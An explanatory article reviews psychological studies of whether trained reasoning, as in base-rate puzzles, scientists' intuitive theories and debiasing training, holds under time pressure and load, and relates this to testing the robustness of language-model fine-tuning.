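# Psychological evidence on trained reasoning giving way under load, as a guide to model robustness

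## What does it mean for trained reasoning to give way under load?

Education and training often teach people to reject an answer that comes to mind easily. A student learns that the earth moves, although it feels still, and a medical trainee learns not to settle on the first diagnosis that seems to fit. Psychologists have studied whether such learning holds when people have too little time, attention or energy to think. A similar question applies to language models, because developers train them to behave in ways that may conflict with what they learned earlier. In people or models, training may have replaced the older tendency or only suppressed it, and the difference may not show under ordinary conditions.

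Young children, for example, tend to say that the sun is alive and that flowers and trees are not, because they treat movement as a sign of life. By about the age of eight, most have moved to a more biological idea of life, based on eating, breathing and growing (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016, *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*). Adults know that the sun is not alive, yet when they have to answer quickly, they hesitate and make mistakes about similar things, such as comets and rivers. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked undergraduates to sort things quickly into living and nonliving. The students were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with those that are natural or move than with artifacts and things that stay still.

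The pattern in hurried answers is too consistent to be just noise. Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, gave 169 Americans the same kind of task twice, and the size of a person's gap between animals and plants in one session strongly predicted its size in the next (a correlation of 0.87). The childhood pattern also returns without time pressure. Some people with Alzheimer's disease judge the sun and the wind to be alive even when nobody hurries them. Shtulman and Harrington report that these patients do normally on physics tasks that make the same processing demands as the biology tasks, and conclude that intuition can be "overridden but not overwritten". Whether that is true of trained reasoning in general is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

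An intuitive response is an answer that comes with little effort, before any deliberation. Override means giving the trained answer instead of a competing intuitive or earlier-learned one. Load is any condition that leaves less time, attention or processing for a task without changing the right answer. For example, an adult who says that a river is alive when answering under a deadline has failed to override an intuitive response under load.

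### The base-rate problem

Psychologists often study override with puzzles in which a stereotype conflicts with a statistic. In one puzzle, an experimenter randomly picks Person K from a study of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. Person K is brave. Is Person K more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? Many people choose fireman because bravery fits the stereotype.

The better answer is businessman. Suppose that nine in ten firemen are brave but only three in ten businessmen are. The group then contains about 299 brave businessmen and fewer than four brave firemen, so a brave person picked at random is a businessman about 83 times out of 84. "Fireman" would be the better answer only if bravery were more than 249 times as common among firemen as among businessmen. Some descriptions are informative enough to make the group sizes irrelevant, as "pregnant" would be in a group of 996 men and 4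 women. Researchers therefore choose mild descriptions such as "brave" and very lopsided groups.

The Person K problem is a conflict item, a test item on which the trained answer and the earlier tendency disagree. To interpret a wrong answer, a researcher also needs control items, which are matched items of similar difficulty on which no earlier tendency competes with the right answer. Researchers usually make one by swapping the numbers, so that the group has 996 firemen and 4 businessmen. The stereotype and the statistic then agree, and anyone who still gets the problem wrong is probably guessing or not paying attention.

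However, this swapped version is easier than the original because the stereotype now helps, and load may well impair performance more on hard items than on easy ones, whether or not any intuition is involved. A neutral item comes closer to the definition. If the group has 996 girls and 4 boys and Person T is "young", the description favours neither group, so the participant has to use the numbers.

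### The dual-process account

The best-known explanation of the "fireman" answer is the dual-process account, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, reflective thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call these Type 1 and Type 2 processing. They distinguish the two by whether they need working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for the task at hand. Type 1 processes run on their own without it, while Type 2 processes depend on it heavily because they involve thinking about hypothetical situations and keeping these separate from one's current beliefs.

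In the classic form of the account, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not correct. For Person K, the word "brave" brings "fireman" to mind at once. To solve the problem, a person has to hold that answer back, consider the group sizes and work out that even a modest share of 996 businessmen outnumbers all four firemen. Each step uses working memory. If something else occupies it, or time runs out halfway, the default answer stands. Later experiments have revised this account by showing that many people who solve such problems have the right answer from the start.

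Evans and Stanovich reject the beliefs that intuition always produces the errors and reflection always produces the correct answers, and that a fast answer must be intuitive. In any experiment on load, a quick mistake alone is therefore weak evidence of an older tendency, because it could also come from misreading the question or deliberating hastily.

Some psychologists criticize the two-process theory, arguing that a single kind of process, working by rules throughout, can explain the same results. Evans and Stanovich accept that many versions of the two-process theory are vague. We can still ask what happens to effortful answers under load, because even a single-process theory has to allow that some answers come sooner and take less effort than others.

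### Kinds of load

Load takes several forms, which interfere with thinking in different ways. Time pressure cuts deliberation short. A concurrent task takes up part of the working memory that deliberation needs. Fatigue comes from what a person did beforehand, such as working a long shift or going a night without sleep, and it may reduce their willingness to make an effort as well as their ability. Poor presentation makes people spend effort finding or decoding information that a clearer layout would give them directly.

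Experimenters sometimes combine these conditions. To capture people's first answers to reasoning problems, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, set a strict deadline and also asked participants to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they answered. A deadline alone might leave a quick thinker enough time to deliberate, and the memory task makes this less likely. But when the two are combined, experimenters can't tell which one caused a given error.

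A further distinction, between intrinsic and extraneous load, comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed in the 1980s to improve teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) defines intrinsic load by the complexity of the material together with the knowledge of the person dealing with it. In the paper's example, a fluent reader takes in the written word "characteristics" as one familiar unit, whereas someone learning to read English has to work through many separate marks and relate them to one another. Extraneous load depends on how the material is presented and what the instructions require people to do with it.

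The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) applies the same distinction to a hospital doctor admitting a patient with suspected heart failure. Reading the electrocardiogram and asking about symptoms are intrinsic to the job. AHRQ counts irrelevant alerts from the records system, messages about other patients and worry about a sick relative as extrinsic load, its name for extraneous load. This definition is broader than the original, which concerned teaching materials and procedures, but it suits the study of load better because it also covers interruptions and stress.

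"Load" as defined above corresponds roughly to this broader extraneous kind. Burying the numbers 996 and 4 in a long paragraph adds load, since the right answer stays the same. Adding a third profession to the group is not load, because it creates a different and harder problem. Making the numbers illegible is not load either, because it removes the evidence that made "businessman" the right answer.

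Intrinsic load still matters, because training can reduce it. Sweller and colleagues argue that the limits of working memory apply to new information and effectively disappear for information that a person has already organised and stored in long-term memory. If that is right, applying a thoroughly learned lesson should take little working memory, so a second task or a deadline should do it little harm. Either would do much more harm to a lesson that the person has to reconstruct step by step each time.

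### From people to language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numerical settings, often many billions of them, to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and writing styles this way, along with common misconceptions and a tendency to continue a text in the manner it began. A model with only this training may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one.

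Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further to change how it behaves. Developers may train it on examples of good replies, or reward replies that people or automatic graders score highly. They hope to produce dispositions, meaning stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. Fine-tuning typically starts from the settings that pre-training produced, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the earlier tendencies remains.

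A question about a novelist who does not exist can serve as a conflict item for a model. Pre-training favours a fluent biography, because texts that ask about a novelist usually go on to describe the novelist. A model disposed to admit uncertainty should reply that it knows of no such person. A question of the same length and format about a real novelist could serve as a control item, provided the model answers both questions about equally reliably without load.

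People and models can be compared under conditions that restrict or crowd the processing of a task, although models do not get tired and may not have a working memory like a person's. For a model, these conditions include a small reasoning budget (the amount of intermediate text it may produce before it must answer) and a long context (all the text available to it when it produces its next output). Developers can also give the model a second task alongside the main one or supply messy input. Psychological findings suggest what to measure under these conditions, but they cannot establish how a model will respond.

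### Two predictions

Training could produce the right answer in two ways. It might add a correction to an older tendency, so that "fireman" still comes to mind first and the trained person then rejects it. Or it might change the first response, so that "businessman" comes to mind first. Franiatte and colleagues draw the same contrast between a "corrective" view of reasoning and a "trained intuitor" view. With plenty of time, both kinds of training lead to the same answer.

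Performance under load should differ depending on whether training only added a correction or changed the first response. If it only added a correction, load should interfere with that correction and expose the older tendency. Performance should then fall further on conflict items than on control items, which is a selective decline. If training changed the first response, there is no correction for load to disrupt. Performance may still suffer, since hurried or distracted people make more mistakes of every sort, but it should fall by a similar amount on both kinds of item, which is a general decline.

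Suppose that, without load, trained participants solve 90 percent of conflict items and 92 percent of control items. If load lowers these figures to 60 and 87 percent, accuracy drops 30 points on conflict items but only 5 on control items, and something beyond ordinary distraction must explain the 25-point difference. If load instead lowers them to 80 and 82 percent, accuracy drops 10 points on both, and there is no sign that an older tendency has returned.

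The kind of mistake people make can also help distinguish a failed correction from general confusion. In one problem that Franiatte and colleagues used, a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children, and participants choose the number of children from four options. The right answer is 20, the intuitive one is 40, and 10 and 60 are fillers. A failed correction should increase choices of 40 in particular, while general confusion should also increase choices of 10 and 60.

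Even without a load condition, response times can help show whether teaching bypasses the conflict between science and intuition or helps people resolve it. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) reasoned that bypassing the conflict should make people faster and more accurate, whereas helping them resolve it might make them only more accurate. They gave 138 undergraduates a tutorial of about seven minutes on either life or matter. On counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied, the students' accuracy rose from 81 to 92 percent, but their speed improved no more than it did for the topic they had not studied. This looks like correction, although a seven-minute tutorial is little evidence of what years of practice would do.

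A selective decline on well-matched items is a good reason to think that an older tendency is still active. The absence of such a decline is harder to interpret, because the load may have been too light to disturb the correction, or practice may have made the correction nearly effortless. If practice did this, people could still have the older tendency and yet give the trained answer under every load the researchers tried.

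## Do experts keep the intuitions their training taught them to reject?

Scientists are a good test of whether enough practice can replace an older tendency, because they learned long ago that the sun is not alive and that the earth moves, and many have used such knowledge throughout their careers. Psychologists have tested whether scientists still hesitate over statements that contradict childhood ideas, and whether they accept mistaken explanations when they have only a few seconds to judge them. There is fairly strong evidence that they hesitate, but weaker evidence that time pressure brings back the old ideas.

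### A test covering ten domains

Before they are taught science, children form intuitive theories, sets of everyday ideas about how some part of the world works. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for traces of these theories in adults. They wrote 200 short statements about nature and asked people to judge each one true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements cover ten domains, including astronomy, evolution, fractions, germs and heat. Each domain has five concepts with four statements each, and half of the statements conflict with intuition.

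In the statements about life, for example, a young child and a biologist would agree that "fish are alive" is true and "rocks are alive" is false. They would disagree about "the sun is alive", which the child accepts, and "coral is alive", which the child rejects. The statements about the sun and coral are conflict items, while those about fish and rocks are control items. All four have the same form, so differences in grammar can't explain a difference in speed. Half of each kind are true, so a habit of answering "true" can't easily explain it either.

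The 65 undergraduates who took this version were less accurate on the conflict items in all ten domains, by 8 to 29 percentage points. They were also slower in all ten, although the difference was reliable in only eight. In 2012 Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study, which had 150 students according to Scientific American. Shtulman and Harrington report that it found signs of conflict for 86 percent of its 50 concepts.

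Mistakes on conflict items are ambiguous, because a student who never learned the science would make them too. The 65 undergraduates got only about half of the conflict items in evolution and mechanics right, as they would have by guessing on a true-or-false test. Shtulman and Valcarcel therefore repeated their comparison of response times using only correct answers, and the differences remained. However, some of the slow correct answers may have been guesses by students who were unsure of the science. Experts provide a better test because they are more likely to know the answers.

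### Older adults and professors

Shtulman and Harrington gave the same kind of test to 104 undergraduates, averaging about 20 years old, and 48 older adults, averaging 65. The lag, or extra time people took to answer conflict items correctly, averaged 0.36 seconds for the younger adults and 0.69 seconds for the older ones. Both groups showed it in every domain. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, so they had not simply forgotten the science.

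The older adults' longer lag does not prove that intuitions grow stronger with age. Older adults answered everything more slowly, taking about 4.5 seconds on control items against 3.5 for the younger group. That slowing alone would stretch a lag of 0.36 seconds to about 0.46. Fractions also account for much of the difference, because the older adults' lag on them was 2.11 seconds. Without fractions, the average lag was 0.54 seconds for the older adults and 0.31 for the younger group. There may still be a real increase with age, but the safer conclusion is that about 45 more years of life had not removed the lag.

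The older adults had very different amounts of scientific training. In the table, the accuracy gap is how many percentage points worse a group did on conflict items than on control items.

| Group | People | Average number of college science and maths courses | Accuracy gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professors | 27 | 3.9 | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 4.2 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
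| Science professors | 10 | 15.9 | 9 points | 0.46 s |

The science professors were the most accurate group on both kinds of item, and their accuracy gap was less than half that of the non-professors. Their lag was also the shortest, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically reliable. Shtulman and Harrington conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people.

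That conclusion is too strong for a sample of ten science professors. Their lag was 36 percent shorter than the non-professors' and 44 percent shorter than the humanities professors', and a statistical test on so few people could easily miss a real difference of that size. The results are compatible with scientific training either having no effect on the lag or shortening it substantially, but they suggest that a career in science had not eliminated it.

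These professors were also not experts in every domain they were tested on, as Shtulman and Young point out. They came from six departments, including geology, psychology and physics, but each judged statements from all ten domains. A geologist may think about inheritance no more often than a historian does, and would then have had little practice at rejecting the intuitive answer.

Experts may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to childhood beliefs. The test counts "being cold can make a person sick" as false, since germs cause colds. But a biologist might well think of hypothermia and wonder what the question means. A few such items would lengthen experts' response times even if they no longer held the intuitive theory.

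Shtulman and Harrington offer two explanations for why the lag lasts so long. Intuitive theories may be like visual illusions, which still fool us after we learn that they are illusions. Or everyday life may keep reinforcing them. The sun looks as if it crosses the sky, people talk about "sunrise", and a "warm coat" sounds like a source of heat. If the second explanation is right, people keep learning the intuition from experience alongside the science, rather than only carrying it over from childhood.

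### Biologists and physicists

Testing scientists in their own field avoids some of the mismatch between people's training and the questions. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill repeated their test of living and nonliving things with biology professors at Yale. The professors still had more difficulty with plants than with animals, although the gap was significantly smaller than among undergraduates. They did little better than the undergraduates on nonliving things such as clouds and rivers, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*.

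Biologists may work with proteins or cells from day to day, and they seldom have to decide whether an orchid is alive. The smaller effect for plants and animals could therefore understate what practice at that exact judgement would achieve. The effect is still evidence that expertise can weaken an old distinction without removing it. The Occidental College sample was too small to establish this.

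Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, scanned the brains of 25 physicists while they judged whether scientific ideas were correct. The physicists were slower and less accurate on naive ideas than on matched control ideas, and a network of regions at the front of the brain was more active. Other research links these regions to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that physicists may still rely on inhibitory control to overcome naive ideas.

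An earlier experiment found something similar. As Shtulman and Harrington recount, Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein showed college-educated adults films of two balls of unequal size falling. Some participants correctly judged it natural for the balls to fall at the same rate, but when they watched the balls do so, activity rose in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps detect errors and conflicts.

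Brain activity of this kind is suggestive but not conclusive, because the same frontal regions become more active in many demanding tasks. They might respond to an item's difficulty even when there is no old belief to suppress. The physicists' answers are stronger evidence because they come from more than twice as many scientists as the ten at Occidental College and show the same pattern of slower and less accurate responses.

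### Can teaching reduce the conflict?

Comparing experts with other people leaves many differences uncontrolled, because people aren't randomly assigned to become physicists. Shtulman and Young therefore tried to make scientific ideas easier for ordinary undergraduates to bring to mind. In their first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter, such as "clouds have weight". Between statements, one group saw scientific images, such as diagrams with an arrow representing the force of weight. Another saw everyday images, such as dumbbells and scales, and a third saw only a cross.

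The students who saw scientific images answered more accurately than the others, but no faster. Shtulman and Young take this to mean that the images helped students choose the scientific answer while the intuitive one still competed with it. But the improvement was not reliably larger on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, so the images may have just made the students more careful. Shtulman and Young think this unlikely, because students who saw everyday images were no less accurate than those who saw the plain cross.

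The seven-minute tutorial in their second experiment gave clearer results. The accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 points to 4 in the topic that students had studied, but did not shrink in the other topic. The extra time that counterintuitive statements required fell equally in both topics, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, so this reduction came from practice with the task.

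Shtulman and Young argue from these results that learning science adds a second way of thinking about a subject and leaves the first in place. However, the students got faster at judging counterintuitive statements just by judging several hundred of them, and scientists judge such statements faster than non-scientists do. Much longer practice might further reduce the extra time these statements take. Experiments on training that changes people's fast answers provide more direct evidence on this.

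### Scientists under a time limit

The studies of scientists described so far don't show whether load stops people from overriding an intuition, because none compared hurried people with unhurried ones. A lag is evidence of conflict, but a scientist who takes half a second longer and answers correctly has still overridden the intuition.

A teleological explanation accounts for something by its purpose. "Pencils are for writing" is a good one, because people make pencils in order to write. Children also accept purposes where science finds none, for example that it rains so that flowers can drink. Most educated adults reject such claims when they have time to think. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested whether physical scientists from top-ranked American universities would accept more of them when they had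 to answer quickly.

Eighty scientists judged 100 one-sentence statements, some of which gave unwarranted purpose-based explanations, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half had 3.2 seconds for each statement and the rest had as long as they liked. The hurried scientists accepted 29 percent of the unwarranted explanations, and the unhurried ones accepted 15 percent (Jarrett, 2012, *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*). On control statements, the two groups' average accuracy differed by only 3 points.

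Overall, the scientists accepted far fewer unwarranted claims of purpose than undergraduates and members of the public, about 22 percent compared with 50 percent. Scientific training may not be the reason, though. In a second experiment, Kelemen and her colleagues found that humanities scholars accepted about as many as the scientists, and also accepted more when hurried. A long education in either field seems to reduce acceptance without preventing it from rising under time pressure. People who are already sceptical of such claims may also be more likely to become academics.

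Time pressure lowered the scientists' scores by 14 points on statements that conflict with what they learned and by almost nothing on the rest, so at first sight the decline is selective. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that purpose-based thinking is a default that scientific training masks.

### Problems with the speeded test

Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, challenge that inference. In their first experiment, they recruited 273 native English speakers online, giving 162 the same 3.2-second limit and the other 111 no limit. Following earlier studies, they kept only participants who got at least 80 percent of the control statements right. Hurried participants also had to answer at least 75 percent of the purpose-based statements in time. These rules removed 62 of the 162 hurried participants but only 11 of the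 111 unhurried ones.

Exclusions this unequal can bias a comparison even when the original groups were alike. Participants who met the rules scored 3.6 out of 7 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, while those who did not scored 2.4. People with high scores also tend to accept fewer unwarranted purpose-based statements. The exclusions therefore probably lowered acceptance of these statements in the hurried group, which would make the effect of time pressure look smaller than it was.

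The 80 percent rule removes anyone whose accuracy on the control statements collapses under time pressure. This hides part of any general decline in accuracy and makes a selective decline easier to find. Kelemen and her colleagues used a similar rule, so the small fall in their scientists' control accuracy may be partly due to who remained in the sample.

Roberts and colleagues' main objection is about how to compare the two declines. Their control statements included true ones, such as "alarm clocks beep in order to wake people up", and false ones, such as "people smoke cigarettes in order to get lung cancer". Nobody supposes that adults secretly believe the false ones. If time pressure makes people accept them anyway, a rise in acceptance of other doubtful statements does not prove that people secretly believe those. The results for the 200 people who met the rules follow.

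| Statements | Accuracy without a limit | Accuracy with a limit | Fall | Standardised effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purposes | 62% | 45% | 17 points | 0.79 |
| False controls | 95% | 86% | 8 points | 1.03 |
| True controls | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.78 |

(The fall on false controls was about 8 points before rounding.)

The raw fall was about twice as large for unwarranted purposes as for false controls, but the standardised effect, d, was smaller. This effect is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People varied widely in how many unwarranted purposes they accepted, with a spread of about 22 points, so a fall of 17 points is a moderate effect. A fall of 8 points on false controls is a large effect because nearly everyone did well on them and the spread was less than 9 points.

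Roberts and colleagues conclude from the standardised comparison that time pressure had a greater effect on false controls than on unwarranted purposes. A second experiment, with 250 Australian undergraduates, showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 21 points on unwarranted purposes (d = 0.96) and by 11 on false controls (d = 1.48). The exclusions were even more uneven, removing 76 hurried participants and 6 unhurried ones.

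The standardised measure isn't clearly better than the raw fall in accuracy. It makes the effect on unwarranted purposes look smaller because people disagree about them, and that disagreement is little evidence of how strongly time pressure affects any one person. But the raw fall is also misleading, because the two kinds of statement started from such different error rates. In the first experiment, errors on false controls nearly tripled, from 5 to 14 percent, while errors on unwarranted purposes rose by less than half, from 38 to 55 percent.

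This whole contrast could arise simply because hurried people become slightly readier to call any statement true. They would often switch to accepting a claim that already seemed half plausible, such as one about trees making oxygen for animals, but would do so much less often for an absurd claim about smoking. Raw accuracy would then fall more for unwarranted purposes, even though time pressure had the same effect on every statement. A greater readiness to say "true" should also have raised accuracy on true controls, but that accuracy fell a little, so haste must have caused some ordinary mistakes as well.

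This objection seriously weakens the case for a hidden belief in purposes, since we would expect a larger raw fall even without such a belief. The finding that time pressure increases acceptance of unwarranted purposes is still secure, but its cause is uncertain. Roberts and colleagues found the effect twice themselves, with falls similar to those in earlier studies.

It is harder to say how far the objection applies to scientists. Roberts and colleagues recruited only people with no more than an undergraduate degree, so they did not test experts. Their unhurried participants accepted 38 percent of the unwarranted purposes, whereas Kelemen's unhurried scientists accepted 15 percent. Jarrett reports that time pressure barely changed the scientists' judgements of simple false statements, which counts against a general readiness to say "true". But if the scientists made almost no mistakes on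 those statements without time pressure, even a small rise, for example from 2 to 5 percent, would more than double their errors.

A fairer test would include false statements that don't involve purpose but that unhurried scientists still accept about 15 percent of the time. If time pressure raised acceptance of unwarranted purposes much more than acceptance of these statements, the case for a selective decline would be far stronger. Tests of language models likewise need control items with the same baseline error rate as the items being studied.

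These criticisms mostly don't apply to the evidence from response lags. Shtulman and Harrington did not exclude people for poor accuracy on control items, and they found a lag on true statements (0.55 seconds) as well as false ones (0.40 seconds). If people in a hurry tended to answer "true", they should have been quick to accept statements such as "coral is alive", but they were slow. Yes-saying therefore doesn't explain the lag well, though unfamiliar examples or doubtful wording may partly explain it.

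### Do both answers come to mind together?

Roberts and colleagues also tested an assumption behind the use of a deadline. If people accept statements that assign an unwarranted purpose by default and need a correction to reject them, then unhurried people should accept these statements faster than they reject them. Unhurried participants in the first experiment took about 4.4 seconds to accept one and 4.5 seconds to reject one. This difference was not reliable, and the undergraduates in the second experiment showed no reliable difference either. The result held when the researchers looked only at statements that divided opinion roughly evenly, so the lack of a difference was probably not due to the accepted statements being harder to read.

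In *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes*, Feeney and Travers reached a similar conclusion by tracking participants' mouse movements as they answered 200 questions about ten domains. The scientific and intuitive answers matched on some questions and differed on others. The cursor's path gives evidence about a choice while the person is still making it. If someone heads toward the intuitive answer and then turns toward the scientific one, the intuition probably came first.

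People were slower when science and intuition disagreed, as in the earlier studies. But intuitive theories did not affect their cursor movements any earlier than scientific theories. Feeney and Travers conclude that people have access to both at the same time. Mouse tracking could miss a very brief head start for intuition, especially if people think before they move, so this result doesn't rule out the older account. The result does agree with the response times that Roberts and colleagues found.

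If both answers come to mind together, people can keep an old intuition after training without giving it as their answer under a deadline. Their answer would depend on which of the two is stronger. A biologist might feel some pull toward calling coral nonliving and still call it alive every time, while a student with a weaker grasp of biology might often call it nonliving. The biologist's accuracy would not decline selectively, and the intuition would show only in slower responses.

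## When does training change the first answer itself?

When two answers compete under a deadline, training should hold if it has made the right answer the stronger one. To test this, a psychologist has to record people's first answers before they have time to reconsider, and compare them with their later ones. Researchers in Paris did this with puzzles like the one about Person K. They found that an explanation of less than five minutes changed many people's first answers, but only on the kind of puzzle it explained.

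### The two-response procedure

A two-response procedure takes a fast answer under a deadline and load, then a second answer with unlimited time. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, used it with base-rate problems, which ran as follows:

1. The screen names the two groups, such as businessmen and firemen.
2. Two seconds later, a three-by-three grid containing four crosses appears for two seconds, and the participant tries to memorise the pattern.
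3. The description of Person K appears for two seconds.
4. The group sizes and the question appear, and the participant has three seconds to choose an answer.
5. The participant rates their confidence and picks the memorised pattern out of four.
6. The same problem returns with no time limit and nothing to memorise, and the participant answers again.

Earlier tests had suggested that three seconds is about as long as people need to read the problem, move the mouse and click. Boissin and her colleagues discarded every trial on which the participant answered late or picked the wrong pattern, because they couldn't be sure the load had worked. This left 84 percent of the trials.

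Comparing a person's first and final answers shows how they reached the final one. Someone who is wrong at first and right later has overridden an intuitive response, while someone who is right both times had nothing to correct.

### Five minutes of explanation

In the first experiment, Study 1A, 101 adults solved a set of problems that included four conflict items and four control items with the group sizes swapped. They then solved three more conflict items without load, followed by a new set like the first. The researchers randomly assigned 50 of the participants to training, in which they read a short explanation after each of the three middle problems. Each explanation included the correct answer, the tempting answer, and the reason the group sizes outweigh the description. The other 51 participants solved the same problems without explanations.

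The trained group's accuracy on fast answers to conflict items rose 48.3 points, from 27.0 to 75.3 percent, while the control group's rose 6.2 points, from 39.6 to 45.8 percent. The trained group happened to start lower but finished about 30 points ahead.

After the explanation, the share of trials with a wrong answer followed by a right one fell by 15.8 points, while the share with two right answers rose by 48.0 points. If the explanation had only taught people to check their first answer, the fast answers would have stayed much the same, and more people would have gone from wrong to right. Nearly half of the people who improved had already been finding the right answer when they reconsidered, and after training they gave it straight away.

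This difference matters outside the laboratory because people such as doctors and drivers may not always have the time or attention to correct an intuition.

Six people in the trained group (12%) kept choosing the stereotype throughout. Before training, the people who later improved had been less confident in their wrong answers than in their right answers to control items, but these six had not. An explanation may help most when someone already senses that something is wrong, but this pattern did not appear in a second experiment with a different puzzle.

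### What lasted and what transferred

Two months later, 34 of the 50 trained participants returned and solved new problems before receiving any further explanation. Their fast accuracy on conflict items was 28.2 percent before training, 76.5 percent just after it, and 58.8 percent when they returned. Their slow accuracy at the same three points was 52.9, 87.0, and 80.6 percent.

Accuracy had therefore fallen by about 18 points for fast answers but only 6 for slow ones. Most people still knew the lesson, but some again needed time to apply it. A test without a deadline would have shown little of the drop in fast accuracy. A second round of training brought fast accuracy back to about 76 percent, no higher than after the first round.

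Trained participants improved no more than the control group on other kinds of problem, such as what place you are in after you pass the car in fifth place (you are fifth, although "fourth" comes to mind). The experiment included only two of these transfer problems before training and two after it, so it could have missed a small benefit. Boissin and her colleagues also note that they had not designed the explanations to encourage transfer.

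People may have learned the shortcut "choose the bigger group" rather than the principle, since that shortcut gives the right answer on every conflict item and every control item. They had not learned to choose the opposite of their first hunch, because that would have made them fail the control items, where fast accuracy averaged 96 percent. Boissin and colleagues reply that training gave no extra benefit on neutral items, such as the one about "young" Person T. That is weak evidence against the shortcut, because people have little trouble with neutral items when they have time to think, so training could improve little. A better test would use an item on which the bigger group is the wrong answer, such as one about a pregnant person from a group of 996 men and 4 women. Anyone who concludes that this person is probably a man has learned the shortcut.

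### Other puzzles and other people

The group had first tried this kind of training on the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The problem about adults and children in a park has the same structure. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, ran two experiments with an eight-second deadline. In the first, fast accuracy rose by 30.0 points after two explanations, compared with 11.9 in the control group. In the second, it rose by 45.7 points after three explanations, compared with 6.1 in the control group.

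In the second experiment, the researchers tested more directly whether people had simply learned to halve the tempting answer, which always gives the right answer to a standard bat-and-ball problem. They included problems with two balls. For example, a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. The tempting answer for one ball is 60 cents, halving it gives 30, and the right answer is 15. Fast accuracy on these problems rose by 22.7 points in the trained group and 6.4 in the control group. At least some people had learned more than halving, although the gain was only half as large as on the standard problem.

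The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Many people who are told that Emery studied robotics and likes AI think he is more likely to be both a cashier and a computer hacker than to be a cashier. He can't be, since every cashier who hacks computers is also a cashier. In the 2022 paper, training raised the accuracy of fast answers to such problems by 44.4 points, compared with a rise of 2.5 points in the control group, but about a third of the trained participants did not benefit.

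Franiatte and colleagues then trained French speakers on all three puzzles in a single session of about an hour. The accuracy of fast answers rose by 45.0 points among the trained participants and 6.4 among the rest. The 147 volunteers were unusually well educated, with 92 percent holding a university degree. Nearly two thirds had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

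These experiments also allow a rough test for selective decline, because each person answered the same problems with and without load. The table gives the trained groups' accuracy on conflict items. The last two columns show how much less accurate fast answers were than slow ones, on conflict items after training and on control items over the whole experiment.

| Training | Fast, before | Fast, after | Slow, after | Fall on conflict items | Fall on control items |
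|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 27.0% | 75.3% | 86.3% | 11.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Conjunction | 15.9% | 60.3% | 62.8% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Bat and ball (second experiment) | 8.3% | 54.0% | 62.5% | 8.5 points | 2.5 points |
| All three, in French | 37.8% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |

In the French study and the conjunction experiment, load reduced performance on the trained problems little more than on the control items. On base-rate problems, load had reduced performance on conflict items by 26.5 points before training, so training more than halved the selective decline but did not remove it. A smaller selective decline also remained on the bat-and-ball problem.

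The true falls in accuracy may be larger, because people who have just given one answer may stick to it, which would make their slow answers worse than they could be. In a preliminary test for the bat-and-ball study, participants gave only one answer to each problem. After one explanation, 67 percent solved a problem without a time limit. After another explanation, 54 percent of the same people solved a different problem in at most 6.5 seconds. Accuracy fell by about 13 points even though they had nothing to memorise.

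The two-month retests were less consistent than the immediate results. On the bat-and-ball problem, fast accuracy fell from 57.8 to 40.0 percent and slow accuracy from 66.4 to 51.5 percent. On the conjunction problems, fast accuracy fell from 63.0 to 42.7 percent, and slow accuracy fell further, from 62.9 to 34.4 percent. Fast answers faded first with base rates, but these results show that they do not always do so.

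Repeating the training sooner may help more. In *Boosting debiasing* (2024), Franiatte and her colleagues gave 120 English speakers two sessions within a week. The second session improved performance further and helped almost everyone benefit, and the effects persisted at a third session two months later.

Belief bias is probably harder to train away. This is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. Boissin, Caparos and De Neys called their 2023 paper on training people to avoid such mistakes *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?*

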